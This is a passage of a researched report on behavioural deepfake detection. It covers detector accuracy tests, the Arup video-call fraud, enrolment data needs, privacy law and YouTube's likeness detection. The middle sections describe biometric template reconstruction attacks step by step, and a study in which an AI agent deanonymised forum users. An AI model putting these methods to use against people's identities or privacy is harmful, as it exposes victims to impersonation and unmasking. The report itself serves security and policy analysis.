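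In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) independently tested some of SemaFor's general detectors. They collected 232 images and 173 videos, most of them fake, that had circulated on social media as political deepfakes or had been falsely called deepfakes. On the videos, three SemaFor detectors had AUCs between 51 and 66 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the best of 12 academic detectors and 78 per cent for the best of three commercial tools.

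An accuracy figure means little without the proportion of fakes in the test. In the same study, about 82 per cent of the videos were fake, so a program that called every video fake would have been right 82 per cent of the time. None of the three commercial tools did as well, and the best was right 77 per cent of the time. Several vendors advertise accuracy above 98 or 99 per cent, but four of the tools that Lin and colleagues tested scored below 65 per cent. They did not test any person-specific models, and there seems to be no comparable independent test of such models on fakes that have circulated in public.

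Farid planned to use behavioural models in the 2020 American presidential election. The Hill's *Experts are studying mannerisms of 2020 candidates* quotes him saying that his team was building them for all the candidates. CNN (2019) reported that he hoped to give journalists access through a website in December 2019. There seems to be no published account of how the models performed on suspicious videos during the campaign, so the project shows that it is feasible to build models for an election, but not that they helped in one.

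Tools for newsrooms are at an early stage. The University of Naples has published the code for *POI-Forensics* and offers the system as a component of vera.ai, a European project on verification tools. In Germany, the broadcaster Deutsche Welle is working with two research institutions on PADSE, which aims to detect fake speech by particular people. Fraunhofer IDMT, one of the partners, argues that existing detectors are reaching their limits because AI can now imitate speaking styles as well as voices. According to Fraunhofer IDMT's *PADSE*, the partners plan to study newsroom workflows, add the detector to verification software and test it with users. They also plan to look for synthetic text attributed to particular people, but the project has no field results yet.

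The human rights organisation WITNESS has more experience with real cases. In March 2023 it launched the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which sends suspicious material from journalists and activists to forensic experts. It has published examples of cases that detection tools solved and cases where they failed or gave unreliable results. In a review of the 2025 cases for Tech Policy Press, WITNESS reported that long, realistic videos made with several tools were outpacing detection.

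### Claims about live calls

Companies also sell identity checks for live calls. GetReal Security (2026), which Farid co-founded, announced that its product GetReal Protect can check throughout a call whether a participant still matches an enrolled identity. It works with Microsoft Teams, Webex and Zoom, and participants must consent to enrolment. If the face stops matching or the voice becomes synthetic, the software alerts the company's security team.

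The announcement calls GetReal Protect the only product that verifies identity continuously, but gives no rates of false rejection or false acceptance. It also doesn't say how much the match depends on behaviour rather than on how the face looks or the voice sounds. TechInformed describes the same checks, citing the company. No independent test of the product appears to be public, so its accuracy is unknown.

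The base rate of impostors also affects how much a mismatch proves. Suppose a company checks 10,000 participants a month and one of them is an impostor. If the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine participants, the security team will get about 100 false alerts and at most one correct one. Staff may soon learn to ignore the alerts unless they can resolve them quickly.

BlackCloak (2026), which protects executives and their families, says in a press release that its product confirms whether calls, messages and emails are authentic instead of trying to spot fakes. This too is a vendor's description of its own product.

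### Showing that a disputed video is real

Because a pass has high evidential value, a behavioural model can also help to defend a genuine video. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, rumours spread that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead and that his government was hiding it with AI video. People claimed to see six fingers on one of his hands in a recorded briefing. He responded with a video of himself ordering coffee in a café and showing both hands, but Grok, the chatbot built into X, labelled that video a deepfake too.

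Chowdhury (2026), in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, explains that the fact-checking site BOOM sent the café video to WITNESS, which passed it to three independent teams. They used several general detectors as well as tools that analyse movement and gaze. The movement and gaze tools showed that the man's behaviour was consistent and his facial movements natural. Some other tools flagged pixels around the coffee cup, which the experts attributed to the strong contrast between the cup and his jacket. The conclusion was that the video was very likely authentic.

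This is a documented use of behavioural analysis on a disputed video, but how much the analysis contributed is unclear. Chowdhury gives no scores and does not say whether the tools compared Netanyahu with earlier footage of him or only checked that a face moved naturally. The teams also based their conclusion on all the tools together.

Some sceptics claimed that a screen in the café showed the year 2024, which would have made the video old footage. A behavioural match could not settle this, because Netanyahu would also move like himself in an old recording. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that two researchers at Northwestern University found that the date on the screen was in 2026. The café posted its own photographs of the visit, and its interior matched a video from the previous September. GetReal Security found no signs of AI in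 the picture or sound, while the Northwestern researchers' analysis of Netanyahu's videos gave mixed results.

The rumour continued anyway. The formula for prior suspicion helps explain why even a good test might not have stopped it. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that a video is fake should still put the chance at 59 per cent after the video passes the test at the Obama model's lip-sync threshold. People who also distrust the experts will lower their estimate even less. Human rights groups now ask WITNESS to check some footage before they publish it, because they expect opponents to call any damaging evidence AI-generated.

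### What could have stopped the Arup fraud?

In January 2024, criminals used a fake video call to steal about US$25.6 million from Arup, a British engineering and design company. A finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in the UK, inviting him to discuss confidential transactions. On the call he saw what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Police said everyone else on the call was an imitation made with video and audio from YouTube (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024).

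Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside. The Standard describes how the false officer spent most of the call giving instructions and ended it in a hurry. The fraudsters added credibility with WhatsApp messages, emails and one-to-one video calls. Within a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts. He discovered the fraud only when he spoke to head office, according to Construction Management.

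A behavioural model might have flagged the fake officer if Arup had enrolled the real one beforehand. But nobody has published a test of such a model on this call, and a short meeting with little conversation gives it little to analyse. Even if it had raised an alarm, the employee would have had to decide whether the cause was fraud or a poor connection.

A call-back would have been more decisive. In a call-back, the employee ends the call and rings the officer on a number from the company directory, not one supplied in the message. This works however well the fake copies the officer's face or mannerisms, because it depends on who answers a known number. It can fail if the criminals have taken over that phone line or altered the directory. At Arup, contact with head office exposed the fraud only after the money had gone. A rule requiring a call-back before any large transfer could have stopped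 the first payment, if the employee had followed it despite the demand for secrecy.

The same check would help against cloned voices. McWalters (2026), of Google Cloud, describes a scenario in which a help desk receives an urgent call that seems to come from an executive, with the right tone, cadence and slight impatience. The caller is a fraudster using a voice clone to obtain the executive's login details. If the clone has copied the speaking habits that a behavioural model measures, the model may pass it, but a call to the executive's known number should still reach the real person.

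An agreed code word tests whether the caller knows a secret. The forgers at Arup could learn how the officer looked and sounded from public recordings, but those recordings would not have contained a code word. A code word needs no software or reference recordings, so a family can use one as easily as a company. However, anyone who overhears the word can reuse it, and a criminal who has broken into a mailbox may find it there. Someone impersonating a superior can also pressure a junior employee into not asking for it.

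Signed provenance records are more useful for recordings than for decisions during a call. The camera, editing program or publisher attaches a record of where a file came from and how it was edited, and signs it with a cryptographic key. If someone later alters the file, the signature no longer matches. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) develops a standard for such records. Unlike a behavioural score, a valid signature can link a video to a particular publisher even if the speaker is ill or has changed their manner.

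But a signature shows who vouched for a file, not whether its contents are true. If Netanyahu's office had signed the café video, people who thought the office was lying would have had little reason to change their minds. Many genuine recordings have no provenance record, so a missing record is weak evidence of forgery. Lin and colleagues warn that people can also make the opposite mistake and trust misleading material because a platform has not labelled it as AI-generated.

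For payments and passwords, a call-back or code word is cheaper than a behavioural model and gives the employee a clearer answer. In a report for the British Home Office, PA Consulting similarly argues that organisations need to change their procedures as well as buy detection tools, because the tools will never be definitive. Behavioural models are more useful when an unsigned video of a public figure appears online and nobody can reach that person or a trusted witness. An analyst can still compare the video with the person's old speeches, although the result may not be conclusive.

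## What does enrolment cost in data and privacy?

Before an analyst can compare a suspicious video with a person's old speeches, someone has to collect the speeches and build a model from them. This can take anywhere from seconds to hours of material, depending on the model. Needing less material saves work, but also makes it easier to enrol people without their consent.

### How much material each model needs

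The table compares what seven systems need from each protected person.

| System | What it examines | Genuine material | Work at enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelenskyy model | Face, arms and voice | At least 8 hours of video | Training a separate model |
| ExposeAnyone | Expression and speech | Eight short videos | Training an adapter |
| POI-Forensics | Face and voice | Ten videos of about 30 seconds | Storing embeddings |
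| Referee | Face and voice | One 3-second clip | Choosing the clip |
| Phoneme profile | Pronunciation | About 4 minutes of speech on average | Fitting mixture models |
| Authorship test with likelihood ratios | Writing style | 3,500 tokens for near-perfect results | Measuring known texts |
| IdentityMailer | Style, timing and contacts | 1,000 to 8,000 sent emails in tests | Training a classifier |

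The eight-hour figure comes from the experience of Boháček and Farid, who published no test with less. Software can download that much material in hours if a few websites hold most of a leader's speeches.

The four-minute figure comes from the Chinese collection in *Profiling the Voice*, where the average speaker's reference set was 34 clips of roughly seven seconds each. By the same calculation, individual speakers had between about 20 seconds and about 14 minutes of reference speech.

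For writing, 3,500 tokens is about 30 emails of 100 words each. At the corporate average of 33 emails a day, an employee might write that much in a day.

A system that needs little data from the protected person has usually been trained on data from many other people. Cozzolino and colleagues trained the networks in POI-Forensics on interviews with 4,608 people and validated them on another 512. Extra reference videos of the protected person cannot correct weaknesses from this training. For example, POI-Forensics does worse on faces in profile, probably because most of the training videos showed faces from the front.

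Very small reference sets also miss much of a person's range of behaviour. Referee needs only three seconds of reference material, partly because Boo and colleagues trained it on fakes as well, so it loses some of a behavioural model's independence from the forger's technique.

### Keeping a model up to date

A model needs maintenance after enrolment. The Obama model failed on interviews until the researchers added interviews to its training material, and a model of President Bongo made before his stroke would probably have rejected him afterwards. People who start using an AI assistant for their emails may need new reference texts too. The model's owner has to notice each change and find genuine later material, which may be scarce. Replacing the encoder also makes the old embeddings useless, so the owner must keep the original recordings or collect new ones.

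Somebody also has to check that the reference material is genuine. Speaker verification, which the Wuhan researchers used to remove stray interviewers, might accept a good voice clone. As more synthetic video appears online, enrolling people from automatically downloaded footage becomes riskier.

A single fake in the reference set can help later fakes pass. Because POI-Forensics keeps only the closest match, a forger's new fake only has to resemble the one already in the set. The earlier fake also makes the test more lenient for every other video. In the earlier example of a consistent person (average −40, standard deviation 10), a questioned segment with a best match of −65 got an adjusted score of −2.5 and failed at a threshold of −1.28. If one of the ten reference videos is a fake whose segments average −90 when compared with the other nine, the average for the whole set falls to −45 and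 the standard deviation rises to 18. The same questioned segment then gets an adjusted score of −1.1 and passes.

Official archives and recordings from before convincing deepfakes existed are safer sources, although old recordings bring back the problem of changed behaviour.

### What a thief can do with a template

A company that loses its customers' passwords can issue new ones, but it can't replace their voices or ways of moving. *LBFTI* (2026), a paper on rebuilding faces from templates, says templates can be exposed through database leaks, breaches by insiders and interception during transmission. The attacker's goal in the paper is to produce an image that passes both the system the template came from and a different system not used to prepare the attack. If the attack succeeds, one leak could threaten accounts elsewhere.

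*Supervised and Unsupervised Alignments for Spoofing Behavioral Biometrics* (2024) uses the term "template reconstruction attack" for rebuilding the original data from a stored template. It cites attacks on speaker verification and on a system that analyses how people write digits by hand, so the danger extends beyond faces.

An attacker may not need to steal the template. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, rebuilt face templates using only the system's yes or no answers. Many systems accept a face if its embedding lies within a fixed distance of the template. The accepted embeddings therefore fill a sphere centred on the template, and an attacker who finds enough points on the surface can calculate the centre.

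The attacker first tries different faces until one passes. From that point inside the sphere, the attacker jumps far enough in a random direction to land outside, then tries the point halfway between the two. If the system accepts it, the surface is further out, and if not, it is closer in. Repeated halving locates the surface precisely. The attacker does this in many directions and solves the resulting equations.

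An invented template with only two numbers shows the last step. Suppose the attacker finds three points on the edge of the accepted region, at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 8). The template (x, y) is equally far from all three, so:

x² + y² = (x − 6)² + y², which gives x = 3

x² + y² = x² + (y − 8)², which gives y = 4

The template is (3, 4), and the attacker never had to know the distance at which the system accepts a face. For a template with d numbers, the expected number of attempts is:

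attempts = 1/FMR + P(d + 1)

Here FMR is the false match rate, the share of strangers' faces that the system accepts, and P is the number of halvings in each direction. For a template of 512 numbers, an FMR of one in 1,000 and 20 halvings, the attack takes 1,000 + 20 × 513 = 11,260 attempts. Rahimi and colleagues then used an image generator to find a face that matched the recovered template. The system accepted the resulting pictures more than 98 per cent of the time.

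The attack assumes that the attacker can submit embeddings directly instead of showing a face to a camera, and can keep trying after a few hundred failures. It would also have to be adapted to the behavioural models described here. POI-Forensics compares a video with about 100 reference segments, so its accepted region is not a single sphere. The Zelenskyy model stores correlations, which discard the timing of each movement, and a thief could not recover the original video from them. The thief could still use the model to test fakes, as Boháček and Farid feared.

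Voice systems that reveal their similarity scores are easier to attack. Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, assumed that the attacker had no recording of the victim and no access to the template, only the score for each attempt. They trained a network to turn speaker embeddings back into speech, so that a change in the embedding produced a predictable change in the score. With 50 attempts per victim, the system accepted the synthetic speech in up to 91.65 per cent of cases. An earlier attack that manipulated raw sound needed at least 10,000 attempts.

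If an ordinary speaker verifier reports its scores, an attacker can use them to imitate a customer whose voice they have never heard. An imitation that the verifier accepts might not fool a friend. The phoneme profile should be harder to attack this way, because the whole-voice embedding makes up only a fifth of its final score.

### When the recordings themselves leak

Enrolment recordings can be more useful to a forger than the template built from them. Each fake in *Profiling the Voice* needed only one genuine clip, and the average speaker's four-minute reference set contains 34 clips that could each be used to make a clone. A forger with hours of video could also train a generator on the person's mannerisms.

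Enrolment adds little risk for a president, because the speeches it uses are already public. The risk is far greater for a finance employee who has hardly any recordings online. If their employer films them for several hours, it creates material that an impersonator would otherwise lack. Deleting the recordings after enrolment removes that risk, but the employee will have to be filmed again when the software changes.

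### Identifying people who want to stay anonymous

A model built to detect impostors can also identify a masked speaker. Cozzolino and colleagues tested this use of POI-Forensics by enrolling up to 200 people, with 100 segments each, and having the system identify the person in a new segment. The table shows the percentage of correct identifications.

| People enrolled | Guessing | Voice only | Picture only | Voice and picture |
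|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 81.0 | 75.0 | 91.0 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 67.6 | 62.4 | 82.0 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 50.1 | 50.0 | 73.3 |

The voice-only column applies to a witness whose face is hidden but whose voice is unaltered. Accuracy falls as the list grows, so the system could not pick a stranger out of a whole country. But an employer trying to identify which of 200 staff spoke to a journalist would be right about half the time from a three-second segment, and could combine several segments. In practice this would be somewhat harder than in the test, where the right person was always on the list.

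Anonymous writers face a similar risk. An embedding such as LUAR, which Malik and Awan used to match emails to Enron employees, can also suggest which employee wrote an anonymous complaint.

Language models can also identify people by combining style with facts. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 people and wrongly named 25. In most of the remaining cases it declined to guess. Each search cost between one and four dollars.

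These users were easier targets than most because people who link to their real names have little reason to hide details in their posts. So the researchers also tested the agent on 33 scientists from a set of interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent named 11 of them, and the researchers themselves judged nine of those names correct.

In a larger experiment by Lermen and colleagues, a language model extracted clues such as interests, biographical details and writing style from each person's posts. The system then searched for similar profiles, and a language model compared the best candidates. When set so that 99 per cent of its matches were correct, the system linked 45.1 per cent of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles. Without the final comparison it linked 4.4 per cent, and an older method that used no language model linked 0.1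 per cent. At the same setting, the full system linked only 2.8 per cent of Reddit users across different film forums.

The results don't show how much style contributed, but the facts people revealed about themselves probably mattered more. This limits how well anonymous writers can protect themselves. Rewriting a text with an AI assistant hides much of the writer's style but leaves in details such as their job, home town and unusual hobby.

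### Enrolment without consent

Public footage can be used to enrol people without their knowledge, so they can't ask anyone to delete the template. Boháček and Farid built their model from YouTube and the website of the Ukrainian president's office, and the Wuhan researchers collected about 400 hours of speech by ten people from Chinese streaming platforms. Their purpose was protective, but a government could use the same steps to build a model of an exiled critic and test it against anonymous recordings.

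### What the law covers in December 2026

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats data about a person's behaviour as biometric data if it results from technical processing and allows or confirms that person's unique identification. An ordinary video of a speech does not meet this definition, but a template made from it may. The regulation prohibits using biometric data to identify someone uniquely unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

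Another exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". A politician's televised speech is public, but the hundreds of correlations that software can calculate from it arguably are not. Newsrooms may have more freedom because the GDPR requires member states to reconcile data protection with journalism, though the details differ by country.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is narrower. It covers only scans of the retina or iris, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. A private company must explain its purpose in writing and obtain a written release before it collects any of these. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The act excludes writing samples and information derived from them. It also excludes photographs, but in *Rivera v. Google* (2017) a federal court let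 a claim proceed over face templates made from photographs.

The two laws treat the three kinds of model differently.

| Model | GDPR | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|
| Gesture | Biometric if the template allows or confirms identification | Arm movements are not on the list, but facial measurements may count as face geometry |
| Voice | Biometric on the same condition | Covered if the template is a voiceprint |
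| Writing style | Arguably biometric, and personal data when tied to a named author | Excluded |

The Illinois act would probably cover the Zelenskyy model because the model uses facial measurements, but it might not cover a version that used only the arms and shoulders. Illinois and EU law differ most on writing. An Illinois employer could build a style model of every employee without being subject to the act, but an EU employer would need a legal basis even if a court decided that style is not biometric.

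The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates biometric systems more by their use than by the part of the body they measure. It classes remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for an unknown speaker, as high-risk, but exempts systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. A check on an enrolled employee during a video call fits that exemption quite well. A newsroom's model of a president fits less well, because the act describes verification as a comparison with biometric data "previously provided", and the president may have provided nothing.

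The high-risk rules for these uses do not apply until 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains that an amending regulation postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. The act's original prohibitions, which have applied since February 2025, include a ban on untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. That ban does not cover downloading the speeches of one chosen politician, because the collection is targeted.

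The GDPR may change too. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a negotiating position on simplifying the EU's data rules. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next. The airline association IATA has lobbied on the biometric part of the proposal. *Digital Omnibus*, a presentation for IATA by Cairney and Jouannin, says policymakers have so far favoured one-to-one checks under the person's "sole control". Such a rule could make it easier to check someone against a template on their own phone, but it would do little to help a newsroom that holds a template of somebody else.

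### Protections and their limits

Keeping the template on the protected person's own device avoids a central database that thieves could steal. This works for a phone that recognises its owner, or for a system such as IdentityMailer, which could check emails before they leave the sender's computer. But most impersonation reaches other people, and they can't test a suspicious video if the check is only available on the protected person's device.

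Local processing also exposes more of the system to an attacker who controls the device. Hwang and colleagues point out that such an attacker can read the similarity score before the software turns it into a yes or no. *Introducing Model Inversion Attacks on Automatic Speaker Recognition* (2023) showed that someone with full access to a speaker-recognition model can synthesise speech that imitates the people it was trained to recognise.

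Cancellable templates are meant to be replaceable if they leak. The software scrambles each template with a setting that the owner can change to issue a new version. Rahimi and colleagues explain that an international standard, ISO/IEC 24745, sets three requirements for protected templates: nobody should be able to recover the original biometric data from a template, nobody should be able to link two templates of the same person, and a leaked template should be replaceable.

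These requirements are hard to meet without losing accuracy. *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems* (2025) tested a scheme that scrambles parts of the template, with an adjustable overlap between them. More overlap improved recognition but also made the template easier to reverse. At the face system's stricter threshold, attackers reversed no templates until the overlap reached 5, when they reversed 0.83 per cent.

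That figure is for a single stolen template. An attacker who steals several protected versions of the same template can combine them, because each number in a protected version gives one equation about the original. If the original has 512 numbers and each protected version has 128, one version gives far too few equations to solve, but four versions give 512. Issuing a replacement after every leak could therefore help an attacker who collects several of them. Once the attacker has rebuilt the face or voice, it will probably match a new template too, since the person still looks and sounds the same.

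Fully homomorphic encryption protects templates during a comparison by letting a server compare two of them without decrypting either. Rahimi and colleagues attacked systems of this kind, because a correct yes or no answer reveals the same information whether or not the template is encrypted. Limiting attempts also helps. At 20 attempts a day, the 11,260 attempts in the earlier example would take more than 18 months. The 50 attempts that Hwang and colleagues needed would take three days, which is a good reason not to reveal scores. The limit has to apply to each template, or an attacker could spread the attempts over many accounts.

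Deletion rules limit how much data can be stolen. The Illinois act requires a company to destroy biometric data once it has served its purpose, or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. Someone enrolled from public video may never have had any contact, so it is unclear when the three years would begin. The GDPR sets no fixed period but forbids keeping personal data for longer than the purpose requires. Deletion under either law does not remove copies that have already leaked, and anyone can enrol a public figure again from the same speeches.

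Both laws also restrict how data is used, and the GDPR generally bars an organisation from reusing it for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Software can only partly enforce these limits. Storing each template separately makes it harder to search for an unknown speaker among thousands of people, but someone who already suspects a particular colleague needs only that colleague's template. The software runs the same calculation to check whether a video really shows her as it does to check whether she is the masked woman in another video. A company that enrols its staff should therefore log every comparison and the reason for it, and let someone outside the security team inspect the log.

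## Who gets protected, and who is left out?

Researchers have mostly built behavioural models of presidents, election candidates and celebrities, who are obvious targets and have hours of footage free to download. In *You’re not acting like yourself*, Libourel and Dugelay modelled Barack Obama, Donald Trump and the former French minister Najat Vallaud-Belkacem. They found 191 videos on Vallaud-Belkacem's YouTube channel but kept only 79, because they needed passages of more than ten seconds in which she spoke to the camera without cuts or zooms. Few private people have anything like that much usable video online.

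Libourel and Dugelay accept that a person-specific method is "not easily scalable to protect everyone" and suggest using it for people such as world leaders. Lin and colleagues call the people VIPGuard protects "VIPs". Their method needs only photographs, but they still chose people with 40 to 60 photographs each in existing image collections.

### Whom forgers imitate, and whom they harm

Counts of deepfakes depend heavily on where the cases come from. Resemble AI's *Deepfake & Agentic AI Incident Database*, run by a company that sells detection tools, listed about 1,600 publicly reported incidents in the year to August 2026. Another vendor, identifAI, analysed more than 10,000 incidents from January 2020 to March 2026. According to Williams (2026), in *Deepfake report finds US & X lead global incidents*, 24.6 per cent were political manipulation and 20.1 per cent were fraud. Press reports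 are a poor guide to how often private people are victims, because the press is more likely to cover a deepfake of a president than a fake phone call to a pensioner.

Resemble AI's 2025 report distinguishes the person imitated from the person harmed. Voronoi, a data graphics site, concludes from the report that deepfakes increasingly harm ordinary people. The distinction matters because a behavioural model is built for the person imitated, while the person who loses money is often someone else without access to it.

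The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints from victims in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. The table shows four categories in which criminals may have imitated a real person.

| Type of fraud | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses | Whom the criminals may imitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | Celebrities, chief executives |
| Business email | 135 | $30.3 million | The company's own executives |
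| Romance and confidence | 626 | $19.0 million | Relatives, or invented people |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | Officials |

These figures include frauds in which AI only wrote the messages or invented a profile, so they overstate the losses from impersonating real people. They also leave out victims who never realised that the criminals had used AI. Calls in which criminals used a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble accounted for just over $5 million. Business email fraud produced few complaints, but losses averaged about $224,000 per complaint. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that older adults bore $352 million of the total, or 39 per cent.

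Financial losses are a poor measure of sexual deepfakes. UN Women's *When justice fails* cites a 2023 report in which 98 per cent of deepfake videos online were pornographic, and 99 per cent of those depicted women. The proportions may have changed since. Podgoršek's *Sexualized violence in the digital sphere* names Kamala Harris and Greta Thunberg among the public figures targeted, but adds that perpetrators also use private photographs. It identifies women, children and LGBTQI+ people as the main targets.

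Women who speak in public face both kinds of attack. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Target Journalists, Especially Women, Worldwide* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report on deepfakes of journalists, says 74 per cent of those targeted were women. *'Virtual rape'* (Davies, 2026) describes a UN Women study in which 41 per cent of women said they had censored themselves on social media to avoid abuse, and 19 per cent said they had held back from speaking out at work. The study covered online abuse in general, so deepfakes explain only part of this self-censorship.

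### Would a behavioural model help them?

A person-specific model could help a head of government more than anyone else on this list, because enough recordings exist to build one, the harm depends on people believing the fake, and journalists may have time to check it. A local mayor faces the same danger but has far less footage and may have nobody to run the test.

An executive's employer can record enough material to build a model of the executive. But many business frauds arrive as emails too short for an authorship test, and calling the supposed sender to confirm a request for money is a better defence.

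For celebrities in fake investment advertisements, the hard part is finding the advertisement, since they know whether they made it once they see it. Mikhail Varshavski, a physician known on YouTube as Doctor Mike, discovered a TikTok video in which a deepfake of him promoted a "miracle" supplement, according to CNBC's *YouTube’s new AI deepfake tracking tool is alarming experts and creators* (2025). Unlike him, his viewers might have needed a behavioural model to recognise the fake, but someone tempted by a supplement is unlikely to look for one.

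A family could easily record the few minutes of speech that a phoneme profile needs. But to protect one grandparent, they would have to enrol every relative a criminal might imitate, and the grandparent's phone would have to run the check during the call. Stress also changes a voice, so the profile might reject a real grandchild calling from a hospital, when a false rejection would do the most harm. A code word avoids this problem if the grandchild can remember it.

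A behavioural model does little against sexual deepfakes, because the harm doesn't depend on viewers believing them. EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, says these deepfakes are meant to discredit, humiliate and silence women in public life. Proof that a video is fake may help a woman whose employer thinks it is real, but it won't stop people from sharing it to humiliate her. The model also needs movement to analyse, and many of these fakes are still images. Victims need someone to find and remove the copies, which requires a system that recognises their faces.

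### YouTube's likeness detection

YouTube offers such a system, a likeness detection tool that searches new videos for the faces of people who have enrolled and lets them ask for fakes to be removed. YouTube built it with the Creative Artists Agency, which represents performers and athletes, and well-known people got access first. *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) lists MrBeast among the first creators to test it in 2025. Members of YouTube's Partner Program, who earn money from their videos, began to get access that October. A pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists followed in March 2026, and entertainers represented by talent agencies in April.

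In May 2026 YouTube opened the tool to all adult channel owners. TechRadar's *YouTube is rolling out its industry-first likeness detection tool* reports that creators disliked having to submit a government identity document. They must also record a short video of their face, and verification can take five days. YouTube calls the feature experimental and does not offer it in every country.

The software makes a template from the selfie video and pictures of the person's face in their own uploads. It then searches each new video once. It doesn't go back through older videos, so it will not find a fake uploaded before the person enrolled.

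The face tool models appearance only. YouTube's description mentions no measurement of how a person moves, and the list of matches can include genuine clips that another channel has reposted. In POI-Forensics, a close match suggests that the video is genuine, whereas a match on YouTube flags the video for the enrolled person to review. A more accurate copy of the face should make a fake easier for YouTube to find, but harder for a viewer to recognise as fake. Face matching could be used to find the videos, and a behavioural model could then help separate the real ones from the fakes.

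Protection for voices is arriving more slowly. In September, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) described voice matching as an extra layer to improve accuracy, while Stout wrote in *Made on YouTube 2026* that it would come later. On 4 December, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026) announced that YouTube was starting to detect AI imitations of participating artists' singing voices. The detector might pick up a singer's phrasing as well as their tone, but the announcement does not explain how it works.

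After a match, the enrolled person can request removal on privacy grounds, make a copyright claim if the video reuses their own footage, or leave it online. YouTube decides on the privacy request and may refuse it, for instance if the video is satire. Since August 2026 a match can also lead to a "likeness claim", which can block a video completely.

It is hard to judge how well the tool works. Amjad Hanif, YouTube's head of creator product, told CNBC that early tests had gone well but gave no accuracy figures. He said creators requested few removals because they were usually content to leave the videos up, but agents and rights advocates blamed confusion and lack of awareness. Varshavski was reviewing dozens of altered videos a week, so even a tool that found every fake would leave a user like him with a lot of work.

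### What YouTube does with the data

YouTube keeps the selfie video, the person's legal name and the template for up to three years after they last sign in, but deletes them if the person turns the feature off. To find enrolled people, the software has to scan the faces of everyone else in a video, including children. YouTube says it discards those scans immediately and cannot use them to identify anyone who hasn't enrolled.

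Critics told CNBC in 2025 that the sign-up terms linked to a Google privacy policy that allowed the company to train AI on public content, including biometric information. YouTube replied that Google had never trained AI models on creators' biometric data and that it used the enrolment data only to verify identity and run the tool. It said it would review the wording but would not change the policy. Two of the critics, Dan Neely of Vermillio and Luke Arrigoni of Loti, run companies that sell likeness protection, so they had a commercial interest. Both said they would not currently advise clients to sign up.

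YouTube's help page now describes a separate, optional consent for using face and voice templates to improve its detection models. Google also states there that it doesn't train its generative models on the enrolment data without the person's consent. This answers part of the criticism, but users still have to trust Google to follow its stated policy.

### Who remains outside these schemes

People with no role on a YouTube channel cannot enrol in the tool, and neither can children, although children are among the main targets of sexual deepfakes. They can still complain about a realistic fake under YouTube's privacy guidelines, but they have to find it first. The tool cannot search other websites, private messages or phone calls.

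TikTok's scheme is narrower. *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (CP24, 2026) reports that the company began gradually releasing it worldwide on 20 November to politicians and accounts with many followers, ahead of elections in countries including Italy and France. Users verify their identity through an outside service, according to *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes* (Kitson, 2026).

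People who can pay have more options. Vermillio and Loti work for celebrities, creators and media companies and search across the internet, so their clients do not have to enrol with each platform separately. GetReal Security and BlackCloak sell identity checks that executives can use on calls. These companies mostly serve people who already have lawyers or a security team. A teacher whose pupils have made a fake of her would probably have to start by filling in a complaint form.

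### Are the models equally accurate for everyone?

A person who can enrol is still poorly protected if the model works badly for them. Libourel and Dugelay compared their behavioural model with two general detectors on about 1,000 fakes of each politician. Their model uses the part of a reenactment program that separates a face's movement from its appearance. It takes 40 frames spread over eight seconds and learns to distinguish the politician's movements from other people's, without training on any fakes. The table shows the AUC as a percentage.

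| Detector | Vallaud-Belkacem | Obama | Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECCE (general) | 66.8 | 82.4 | 81.8 |
| SBI (general) | 91.2 | 95.8 | 78.5 |
| Behavioural model | 91.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 |

The general detectors were much less consistent. Libourel and Dugelay note that most of the drivers were white actors, and suggest that this made traces of manipulation easier to see in the fakes of Obama. SBI's results are consistent with that explanation, since it scored 17 points higher for Obama than for Trump, but RECCE scored almost the same for both.

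The behavioural model's AUC for face-swaps was 98 per cent for each of the two men and 91 per cent for Vallaud-Belkacem, the only woman and the only French speaker of the three. Her sex or language might explain the gap, but so might her camera or the range of places where she was filmed. A proper comparison would need many people from each group, recorded under similar conditions.

Unequal training data may matter too, as CUPID's weak results on Korean faces suggest. The phoneme studies covered only English and Chinese, so their results don't show how often a profile would reject a Welsh or Yoruba speaker. Accent could matter even within one language if the software that marks out the phonemes was trained on other accents.

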